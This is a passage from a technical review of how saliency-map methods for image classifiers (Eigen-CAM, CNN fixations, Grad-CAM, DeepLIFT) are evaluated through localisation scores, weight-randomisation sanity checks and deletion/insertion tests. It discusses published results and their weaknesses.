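Muhammad and Yeasin describe that earlier protocol differently, writing that for all previous methods "the computation of IOU metric was for the correct predictions ...". This suggests that images the network mislabelled were left out of the calculation, whereas the fixations paper's definition counts them as failures. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the label, which they say allows "the computation of IOU for the entire validation set". A mislabelled image could therefore count as a success for Eigen-CAM but never for CNN fixations.

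The difference between the two rules matters most for AlexNet, whose top prediction is correct for only about 57% of the validation images. A method that drew a perfect box every time would still have an error rate of about 43% under the fixations paper's rule, compared with zero under Eigen-CAM's.

A rough estimate, which comes from neither paper, shows how much this changes the comparison. CNN fixations scored hits on 34.3% of all images, and AlexNet had labelled every one of those correctly. Its hit rate among correctly labelled images was therefore about

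$$\frac{34.3}{57} \approx 60\%$$

Eigen-CAM's hit rate was 47%, but that was measured over all images. AlexNet's exact accuracy hardly matters here, since an accuracy of 55% would give 62% and an accuracy of 60% would give 57%.

This doesn't prove that CNN fixations was better, because the images that a network labels correctly probably show their objects more clearly. To match Eigen-CAM over the whole set, CNN fixations would also need good boxes on about 30% of the mislabelled images. That seems possible, since a network that mislabels a dog's breed may still rely on the dog, but neither paper reports the actual share. If Eigen-CAM's boxes were equally good on correctly labelled and mislabelled images, its error rate under the stricter rule would be about 73%, the worst in the AlexNet column above.

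The ResNet-101 result is easier to interpret because CNN fixations had the lower error rate despite the stricter rule. Counting its good boxes on mislabelled images could only increase the method's lead. On DenseNet-121, CAM would overtake Eigen-CAM if CAM drew good boxes on a few hundred of the mislabelled images.

Requiring the right label also distorts the comparison between CAM and CNN fixations. To use CAM on AlexNet, researchers had to replace the fully connected layers and retrain, which lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. If the modified network classified about 48.5% of the images correctly, CAM's hit rate among those was about 68%, higher than the estimate for CNN fixations. CAM's higher error rate on AlexNet may therefore be due to the less accurate classifier rather than the quality of its maps.

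### How much depends on drawing the box

The table's CAM and Grad-CAM scores are another reason for caution. GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 all have the kind of head that CAM requires, so their CAM and Grad-CAM maps should be nearly identical apart from the negative values that Grad-CAM removes. Yet Grad-CAM's error rate is 14 points higher on GoogLeNet, 17 on ResNet-101 and 20 on DenseNet-121.

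The 20-point gap between two nearly identical maps probably comes from the layer, the threshold or some other detail of the code. Mopuri and colleagues used the thresholds from the original CAM and Grad-CAM papers, but tuned the outlier removal for their own method on held-out images. Muhammad and Yeasin kept everything above 5% to 15% of the map's maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest connected region. If such choices can change scores that much, a 12-point lead for Eigen-CAM is weak evidence that its maps are better.

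A small experiment shows the effect of the threshold alone. Rattenberry (2022), in *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, stamped a watermark on chest X-rays and measured the overlap between each map and the watermark. In one run with a ResNet-34, the average IoU over ten images changed as follows:

| Threshold (share of maximum) | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
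| 50% | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| 80% | 0.338 | 0.286 |
| 90% | 0.236 | 0.292 |
| 95% | 0.075 | 0.136 |

Eigen-CAM wins at the two lower thresholds and Grad-CAM at the two higher ones, although the maps themselves are the same throughout.

### CNN fixations on other photographs

Mopuri and colleagues also tested whether their maps cover an object pixel by pixel. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise bikes, cars and people, the three classes in the Graz-2 dataset, and blurred the dots into heatmaps. They scored the heatmaps by pixel precision at the equal error rate, which is usually the threshold where precision (the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object) equals recall (the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights).

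CNN fixations scored 71.21% on bikes, 62.15% on cars and 61.27% on people, for a mean of 64.88%, compared with 60.09% for Grad-CAM and 36.88% for pixel gradients. The paper calls the method's lead over the others huge, but it is less than five points over Grad-CAM, on 150 test images per class. The paper attributes the lead to resolution, since methods that stretch a coarse grid over the photograph lose precision at the object's edges. That is a plausible reason to prefer CNN fixations for outlining objects.

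CNN fixations' advantage over pixel gradients disappeared in another test. Using a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the researchers drew a single box on each test photograph from PASCAL VOC 2007. The two datasets have different object categories, so the network's label couldn't be used to judge whether a box was correct. CNN fixations had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.36, the same as pixel gradients. CAM scored slightly lower, at 0.30 and 0.33.

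### The 2026 comparison

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM on the same images, using the same layer and rules. They used 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and 859 brain scans with outlined tumours. The networks were EfficientNets, a newer family than those in the ImageNet table. They kept only photographs in which the predicted class had an annotated box.

| Images | Average share of image | Median lift: Eigen-CAM | Median lift: Grad-CAM | Pointing: Eigen-CAM | Pointing: Grad-CAM |
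|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC objects | 44.4% | 1.02 | 1.53 | 55.5% | 89.0% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 0.69 | 1.30 | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 1.03 | 3.01 | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Pituitary tumour | 1.41% | 0.25 | 0.84 | 6.0% | 1.3% |

On the photographs, Eigen-CAM's median lift was almost exactly at chance level, and its pointing score was only 11 points above that of a random pixel. With the threshold at half of the maximum, its average IoU was 17.1%, compared with 37.8% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also scored higher at thresholds of 30% and 70%.

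Eigen-CAM often located the object very well and often missed it almost completely, so its median lift of 1.02 doesn't mean that all its maps were vague. At most 13.4% of the map's brightness fell on the object in the bottom quarter of the photographs, and at least 85.6% did in the top quarter, slightly more than the 85.2% for Grad-CAM.

One possible reason is the sign problem, which is easy to correct in an uncentred map after a ReLU. EfficientNets use Swish instead, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the values just before it, which can be negative. The map can then have both bright and dark regions, and the decomposition may swap them. They applied no sign correction to Eigen-CAM, arguing that the original method has none.

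In their experiments with a related map, whose channel weights came from the gradients, correcting the sign raised the pointing score on the photographs from 31.2% to 90.5%. They don't report the same correction for Eigen-CAM. Its poor score may therefore be partly due to an avoidable plotting fault, and might not carry over to VGG-16. Uncorrected code could still produce misleading maps on any network whose activations can be negative.

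The researchers were also testing a rival method of their own, SVD-Fusion CAM, which had a lift of 1.71 and a pointing score of 94.7% on the photographs. They chose its layers and settings on separate training images, while the older methods had to use the last convolutional layer. This gave their method an advantage, but it doesn't explain the gap between Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM, neither of which is theirs. They also report that their method's average IoU was 26.1%, well below Grad-CAM's.

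The brain scans are harder because the tumours are small. For pituitary tumours, the smallest of the three types, Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM both had a median lift below chance. This was the only tumour type for which Eigen-CAM's brightest point hit the target more often than Grad-CAM's, although it still missed 94% of the time.

### When a faithful map misses the object

Grad-CAM's lift was 3.01 for meningiomas and only 1.30 for gliomas. The two types cover similar areas, so size doesn't explain the difference. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for each type. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so most of the useful evidence probably lies inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there, which the classifier may also use. If it does, a faithful map would highlight tissue outside the outline and score lower.

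This is a guess about the classifier, and the paper doesn't test it by altering the swollen tissue. But the same thing would certainly happen with the classifier that recognised boats by the water. A faithful map would have a lift of zero, while a false one that outlined the hull could get a perfect score.

A low score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The map may be wrong about the network, or the network may rely on something outside the box. Someone who assumes the map is wrong could discard a map that correctly shows the network using a shortcut.

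A faithful map can also score poorly because it highlights too little of the object. If the "boat" score depends only on a small sail, a faithful map covers only a fraction of the box around the whole boat, so its IoU is low. Spreading the map over the rest of the boat would raise its IoU but make it less faithful.

### Why a perfect score would not be enough

A method can locate objects well without explaining what a network has learned. For example, a separate object detector might draw excellent boxes, but if they were presented as explanations of VGG-16, they would be the same for a VGG-16 with random weights. Even a program that always marked the centre of the image would probably do better than a random pixel in the pointing game, because people tend to put their subject near the middle.

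Real methods can benefit in a similar way. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, had the best pointing score of the older methods on the brain scans (30.7%), even though its maps barely changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the classifier head. Feature maps often respond strongly to whatever stands out in an image, which is often the labelled object.

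A box also doesn't show which part of the object mattered. A map that fills the whole boat gets full marks whether the network used the sail, the hull or the name painted on the bow. In the earlier gull-and-sail example, Eigen-CAM's map would get a perfect score against a box drawn around the gulls, although the gulls contributed nothing to "boat".

Location scores are useful to people who want to find objects without paying for hand-drawn boxes. These people don't need the map to be faithful, and Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the label, could have an advantage when the classifier is often wrong.

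Overlap can test faithfulness if the researcher controls where the evidence is. Rattenberry assigned the X-ray labels at random and put the watermark only on the positive images, so a network could reach high accuracy only by using the watermark. Eigen-CAM's IoU, averaged over all the thresholds, was 0.224 in the ResNet-34 run described above, but zero in another run where the network reached 98.5% validation accuracy. Grad-CAM also averaged zero in that second run, so neither method's maps showed the watermark that the network needed. Each run used only ten images, too few to rank the methods reliably.

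## Whether the map changes when the classifier or the target class changes

In a randomisation test, researchers replace some or all of a network's trained weights with random numbers, make the saliency map again, and measure how much it has changed. A VGG-16 with random weights can't recognise a boat, so if its map for "boat" looks the same as the trained network's, that map can't explain how the trained network recognises boats.

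Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and used an edge detector to show why it is needed. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Someone who expects the hull of a boat to matter could easily accept an outline of the hull as an explanation.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

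In the main version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layer, then the layers before it one block at a time, until no trained weights were left. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a normal network learned about the digit 3 should look different for a network that learned nothing general about it.

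Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights did. Its maps were also among the most similar to an edge detector's output. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. But their own version still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer.

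With gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately, though it stayed high when the signs were ignored. The outline persists because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which randomising the network doesn't change.

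Adebayo and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT, which also multiplies by something taken from the image, namely each pixel's difference from the reference.

### The modified method that passed

Sixt and colleagues tested DeepLIFT along with other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward propagation rule. Most of the others were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among units layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. The main experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet validation images.

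The researchers randomised the weights from the last layer to the first, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. They also made two maps of each image without changing the weights, one for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

For most of the modified methods, the SSIM was close to 1 in both tests, so the maps stayed nearly the same even when some of the convolutional layers were random. In one example, an LRP rule that uses only positive contributions produced VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" whose absolute differences, after normalisation, added up to 0.000371. These maps are too similar to explain why the network preferred one animal to the other.

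DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. Its maps changed with the weights, and it was among the methods whose maps for the correct and random classes had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8.

It's hard to say what SSIM a faithful method should produce. Two classes can depend on some of the same pixels, and a patch that raises every logit equally appears on every uncorrected DeepLIFT map. A value of 0.6 could therefore reflect a real overlap in the evidence. Overlap is a much less plausible explanation for a value of almost exactly 1 across hundreds of unrelated pairs of classes.

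### Why the later layers stop mattering

Many of the failing methods pass back only positive contributions. At each layer, they multiply a list of scores by a matrix that has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form

$$C = c\,\gamma^T$$

Let $v$ be the list of scores arriving from the later layers, including everything that depends on the chosen class. Passing it back gives

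$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of the pattern $c$. Software normalises a map before drawing it, which removes the scale, so changing the class can at most flip the map's sign.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and the backward step multiplies by one of these matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

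Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If "boat" starts with the scores (1, 0) and "gull" with (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. It would be 1 if the two lists had the same proportions.

| Layers passed | Similarity using $A$ | Similarity using $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0 |

With $A$, each step mixes the two scores and never subtracts one from the other, so the lists for "boat" and "gull" soon become almost the same. Making one entry negative, as in $B$, keeps the lists completely distinct.

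Sixt and colleagues measured the same effect in real networks by sending random lists of scores back from a late layer. For nearly all the modified methods, the lists converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but DeepLIFT's did not.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its full Linear rule keeps separate multipliers for positive and negative changes and lets them mix. Suppose an input has risen above its reference value. Through a positive weight, it raises the next unit, so DeepLIFT uses that unit's multiplier for positive changes. Through a negative weight, it lowers the next unit, so DeepLIFT uses the multiplier for negative changes:

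$$m_i^{+} = \sum_j \left( w_{ji}^{+}\, m_j^{+} + w_{ji}^{-}\, m_j^{-} \right)$$

Here $w_{ji}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $w_{ji}^{-}$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The two terms can cancel, much as the entries of $B$ do.

To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, so that positive changes went back only through positive weights and negative changes only through negative ones. The two separate chains this creates should both converge, because multiplying two matrices with no positive entries gives one with no negative entries. The altered DeepLIFT did converge, which is good evidence that the mixing is what preserves information about the class.

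Negative entries don't always prevent convergence. A common version of LRP, which gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1, still converged.

### The part of a DeepLIFT map that comes from the photograph

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to qualify DeepLIFT's passing result. DeepLIFT's last step multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference, so with a black reference, black pixels score zero whatever the network's weights are. A white sail against a night sky would therefore stand out on the map even if the weights were random.

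Their main measurements are for integrated gradients, which has the same last step. On an Inception network with randomised weights, leaving out this multiplication cut the SSIM with the original map by almost half. They say the same explanation applies to DeepLIFT, and show that its maps do change when the weights are randomised if the multiplication is left out. They recommend comparing maps made with and without it. The version without it no longer divides up the change in output, so it is useful as a check but not as a replacement.

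This is compatible with what Sixt and colleagues found. A DeepLIFT map depends on the weights, the chosen class and the structure of the photograph. If DeepLIFT behaves like gradient times input, random weights mainly disturb the signs and relative sizes of the scores, while the outline persists. Showing only absolute values would then hide much of what depends on the network. It's safer to show positive and negative scores in different colours.

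### Eigen-CAM after randomising the head

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the weight test on 60 brain scans, using the EfficientNet they had trained to classify tumours. They started with the classifier head and worked towards the input. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map, ignoring its sign, and the standard deviation over five random draws:

| Layers randomised | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM |
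|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.330 ± 0.013 | 0.920 ± 0.005 |
| Head to a middle block | 0.539 ± 0.217 | 0.278 ± 0.086 | 0.553 ± 0.112 |
| Head to a shallow block | 0.387 ± 0.096 | 0.302 ± 0.090 | 0.575 ± 0.081 |

Eigen-CAM's 1.000 follows from its formula, which doesn't include the head. LayerCAM's 0.920 is more surprising, because its map depends very little on the class score even though its formula includes that score's gradient.

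Eigen-CAM's map depends on the features the network learned, but not on how the classifier uses them to choose a diagnosis. Its correlation fell to 0.539 and then 0.387 as more of the convolutional layers became random. An edge detector would score 1.000 in every row, because it doesn't use the network at all. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe Eigen-CAM, along with LayerCAM, as similar to an edge detector, with a map that mostly follows the structure of the image instead of what the model learned.

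The differences in the lower rows are too small to support a ranking, partly because the results varied so much between draws. Two unrelated maps also wouldn't average zero on this measure. The maps have only 8 × 8 cells, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar values. As a rough estimate (not from the paper), two unrelated maps with about eight independent regions would have an average absolute correlation of 0.3. Grad-CAM's 0.330 may therefore mean that almost none of the original map remained.

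### What the test might find for CNN fixations

No published test appears to measure how much the maps from CNN fixations change when the network's weights are randomized. The method's rules give some hint of the likely result, but this is conjecture.

CNN fixations follows only positive contributions, like many of the methods that failed. The proof about matrix products doesn't apply directly, because the trace keeps or drops units instead of multiplying scores. The trace still has a similar tendency, because its paths can merge in the convolutional layers but never branch. If the traces for two labels reach the same units in the last pooling layer, their dots must be identical.

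If class information fades in VGG-16's fully connected layers, CNN fixations would trace most pairs of labels back to nearly the same units. Randomising those layers might not change the map much either. About half of the random weights would be positive, so the trace could still collect almost every active unit in the last pooling layer. CNN fixations would then fail the test for much the same reason as Eigen-CAM, even though it starts from the label.

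GoogLeNet and ResNet-101 have only one fully connected layer, so randomising it would replace the channels that support the label with a random selection of active ones. The dots should move more, unless the strongest channels all peak over the same object. The result for VGG-16 could also be better if the code keeps only the top few contributors at each fully connected layer.

### Why an unchanged map can be right and a changed one wrong

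Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that random noise gets an excellent score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM of a patch includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two independent patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero if $C_2$ is small compared with the variances. The method appears highly sensitive to the weights although its maps contain no information. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which gives gradient maps an unfair advantage.

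Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced noise in the maps by averaging them over 50 slightly altered copies of each image. Gradient maps then looked much less sensitive to random weights. But the largest SSIM gap between methods on VGG-16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so this kind of noise seems to explain just part of the gap.

Another objection is that randomising only the classifier leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a smooth lake, no classifier on top of them can use the lake, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after the classifier is randomised.

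Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose there are equally many activations over a boat and over the water, and those over the boat are at least ten times as strong. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the boat's total contribution to a random unit is positive, the water's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. With ten times as many water activations, the limit rises only to about 10%. This could also help keep CNN fixations' dots on the boat in a partly random network, because each convolutional step picks the channel with the largest contribution.

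Skip connections preserve even more of a network's output when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values because the skip connection carried the earlier activations past the random layer. The explanation barely changed, which was appropriate given that correlation.

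These objections justify some similarity between the maps, but not a correlation of exactly 1.000 for every possible head. In the earlier gull-and-sail example, swapping the head's two weights would move all the evidence for "boat" from the sail to the gulls. Eigen-CAM's map would highlight the gulls in both cases, so it can't be faithful to both classifiers.

Hedström and colleagues suggest randomising from the first layer upwards or randomising the whole network at once. For the second option, they replace the similarity score with the relative change in the map's complexity:

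$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A positive $q$ means that the map became more complex, as they expect for a faithful method. This comparison avoids the problem of inherited features but leaves out the head-only stage, where Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM differed most clearly. That stage is still needed to check whether a map reflects the class decision.

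### When the measure or the task decides the result

Whether a map passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because smooth maps with no negative values score as similar even when their peaks are in different places.

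Comparing only the finished maps can also miss changes inside the calculation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats an attribution method as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the image and measures the distance between two such sets. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even where the pixel maps looked alike. A test of CNN fixations could compare the units selected at each layer as well as the final dots. However, a difference in the paths doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

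Results can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three detectors and found that the detector mattered more than the method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, where it is identical to the ordinary gradient because the detector has no ReLUs. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high even as the pattern moved across the image. A method that passes these checks on VGG-16 therefore may not pass them on a different architecture.

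Even a clear pass is weak evidence that a map is faithful. A program that generated random dots from the network's weights and the class number would pass, because its map would change whenever either of them changed, but the map would explain nothing. DeepLIFT provides a less artificial example. Its map can highlight different parts of the same boat depending on whether the reference is black or white, and this test gives no reason to prefer either map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues would use them only as pass-or-fail tests, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation as one diagnostic among others.

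Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures come from the images used in the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and similar maps would then be correct for both. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, could cause the same problem.

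To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photographs on a random network and on one without fine-tuning. By this standard, guided backpropagation passed, and so did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

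The experiment shows that guided backpropagation is more than an edge detector, but it doesn't show that its maps depend on the head. Fine-tuning can also change the convolutional features, making them respond less to baboons. A method that ignores the head could therefore pass the same test, and Eigen-CAM might well pass it.

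## Tests that remove evidence and tests where the evidence is known

If a "boat" score depends on the sail, hiding the sail should lower the score. Removal tests use this idea to grade a saliency map. They alter the photograph's pixels in order of their scores on the map and track the class probability. A map of random dots can pass a randomisation test, but it should do badly here because its top-scoring pixels matter no more than the rest.

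### Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping

Pixel flipping is the simplest removal test. It changes pixels one at a time or in small groups, starting with those with the highest saliency scores, and records the class score after each change.

Deletion works the same way, but it replaces the pixels with a substitute, such as black or a blurred copy, until none of the photograph is left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are replaced. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts with the substitute image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

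Suppose a photograph has four equal patches, and the network's probability for "boat" is 0.05 plus a fixed amount for each visible patch: 0.50 for the sail, 0.30 for the water, 0.10 for the hull and nothing for a gull. One map ranks the patches correctly, and another puts the whole boat first:

| Patches removed | Sail, water, hull, gull | Hull, sail, water, gull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
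| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The second map looks more sensible, because it marks the boat before the water, but it gets the worse score.

Insertion gives areas of 0.71 and 0.56, which are 1 minus the deletion areas. In a network that adds up its patches, insertion and deletion always agree if they use the same substitute. They can disagree when patches interact.

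Suppose instead that the network gives a probability of 0.95 if either of two sails is visible and 0.05 if both are missing. A map of four patches ranks one sail first and the other last. This map gets the best possible insertion score, because the probability jumps as soon as the first sail appears, but the worst possible deletion score, because the second sail keeps the probability at 0.95 until the final step. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary.

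### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT with a variant of deletion that compares two classes. They trained a small CNN to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels.

The DeepLIFT paper reports a test that subtracts each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8". The test erases the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measures the change in the log-odds, $\log(P_3/P_8)$. The log-odds equals the logit for "3" minus the logit for "8".

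On 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Using the Rescale rule on some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to the researchers that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on these digits. DeepLIFT's lead therefore probably came from RevealCancel treating positive and negative evidence separately, and not from using a reference alone.

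Digits suit this test unusually well because an erased pixel turns black, like the background, so an 8 without its left side looks much like an ordinary 3. But black was also DeepLIFT's reference, so the test measured almost the same thing that DeepLIFT estimates. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same advantage, but guided backpropagation, which uses no reference, did not.

The test covered neither CNN fixations nor Eigen-CAM. It wouldn't be useful for Eigen-CAM, because that method's maps for "8" and "3" are identical, so every difference would be zero and there would be nothing to erase.

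### DeepLIFT in two comparisons from 2025

Klotz and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with four other methods on satellite images, using ResNets and 1,024 test images from each of three datasets. One of their measures, iterative removal of features (IROF), divides the image into segments and removes them in order of average score. A higher value means the prediction falls faster. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM tied for the best average, at 0.61. This was clearly better than random scores, at 0.47, but only slightly better than the other three methods, which averaged about 0.58.

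Another measure, the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between the scores of the removed pixels and the drop in the prediction. DeepLIFT averaged 0.69, Grad-CAM 0.71 and random scores 0.40. Occlusion had the highest average, 0.73, but it makes its map by covering parts of the image, which is similar to the test.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked 15 methods on ten measures of faithfulness, using ImageNet photographs and retinal scans. The table gives DeepLIFT's scores, with its rank among the 15 methods in brackets. A method ranked at random would have a mean rank of 8.

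| Images and network | Insertion | Deletion | Mean rank on ten measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.526 (3rd) | 0.232 (13th) | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.575 (2nd) | 0.243 (11th) | 6.9 |
| Retina, ResNet | 0.932 (joint 2nd) | 0.308 (10th) | 8.1 |
| Retina, EfficientNet | 0.847 (2nd) | 0.362 (11th) | 7.8 |
| Retina, DeiT | 0.784 (9th) | 0.384 (3rd) | 5.8 |

The paper also includes a test on ImageNet with DeiT, a transformer rather than a CNN. Its detailed scores for that task are identical to those for the retina scans with EfficientNet, so they are unusable.

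On all four CNN tasks, DeepLIFT was near the top for insertion and in the bottom half for deletion. On the transformer, this pattern reversed. On ImageNet with ResNet, Grad-CAM came second for deletion and twelfth for insertion. With only one of the two tests, either method could have looked much better than the other, depending on which test was used.

The insertion results look doubtful for another reason. LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results, came first or second for insertion on the two ImageNet tasks in the table. Yet Guo and colleagues gave it only ten altered copies of each image, too few to determine separate weights for the 196 patches into which they divided the image. They included no random ordering for comparison, so it's unclear how good an insertion score of 0.526 is.

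A third measure removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sum of their scores predicts the drop in the model's output. On ImageNet with ResNet, DeepLIFT's correlation was −0.001, but the best of the 15 methods reached only 0.057. Such low correlations are roughly what one would expect, because Ancona and colleagues proved that single-pixel scores can't capture how pixels interact.

Guo and colleagues argue that a single ideal map would come first on all ten measures. Their proof relies on a map whose summed scores rank every set of pixels by the effect of removing it, and such a map doesn't always exist. Suppose a network recognises a boat if it sees the sail and mast together, or the hull and anchor together:

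- Hiding the sail and mast changes nothing, because the other pair remains. Hiding the sail and hull breaks both pairs, so the hull needs a higher score than the mast.
- Hiding the hull and anchor also changes nothing. Hiding the mast and anchor breaks both pairs, so the mast needs a higher score than the hull.

No scores can meet both conditions, so some of the disagreement between measures may come from the network itself rather than from bad maps or badly designed tests.

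Both comparisons used DeepLIFT from the Captum library, with a reference of zeros. If Captum still lacks RevealCancel, a limitation noted in the original software's README, they tested only Rescale. Their mixed results would then be weak evidence about RevealCancel, the version that did best on handwritten digits.

### Eigen-CAM on photographs and brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on 180 images from each of their two datasets. These are the mean areas:

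| Images | Test | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.573 | 0.361 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.640 | 0.837 |
| Brain scans | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.556 | 0.465 |
| Brain scans | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.706 | 0.823 |

Eigen-CAM came last of ten methods in both the deletion and insertion tests on the photographs. On the brain scans, it was last for deletion and second last for insertion. The tests did not include DeepLIFT or CNN fixations.

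This is fairly strong evidence that Grad-CAM's maps follow the class score better in these networks. Both methods plot the same layer, so the tests remove coarse regions for both, and the gap is unlikely to come from removing large regions for one and scattered pixels for the other. The deletion and insertion results also agree, which they did not for DeepLIFT.

The result is weaker evidence about Eigen-CAM on other networks. Eigen-CAM's maps again had no sign correction, and if a map had the wrong sign, the test would remove the background first and the object last. Such maps could account for part of the gap. The results also include no random ordering, so it's impossible to tell whether Eigen-CAM did better than chance.

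The two-layer version of the researchers' own method had the best insertion score on the brain scans, at 0.847, but its deletion score of 0.510 was worse than Grad-CAM's. They attribute the poor deletion score to flaws in the test, because their finely structured map leads it to remove scattered pixels and because altered brain tissue looks nothing like the training scans. This is plausible, but insertion also uses altered scans, so the same doubt should apply to their method's best score.

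### Images unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the network images unlike any in its training data. If a black rectangle covers the sail in a photograph of a boat and the "boat" score falls, the cause could be the missing sail or the rectangle itself.

Removing evidence can also raise the score. When Klotz and colleagues covered some agricultural land with black, as described earlier, the network became more confident that the image contained agricultural land. A deletion test would therefore penalize a map that correctly ranked the covered land first.

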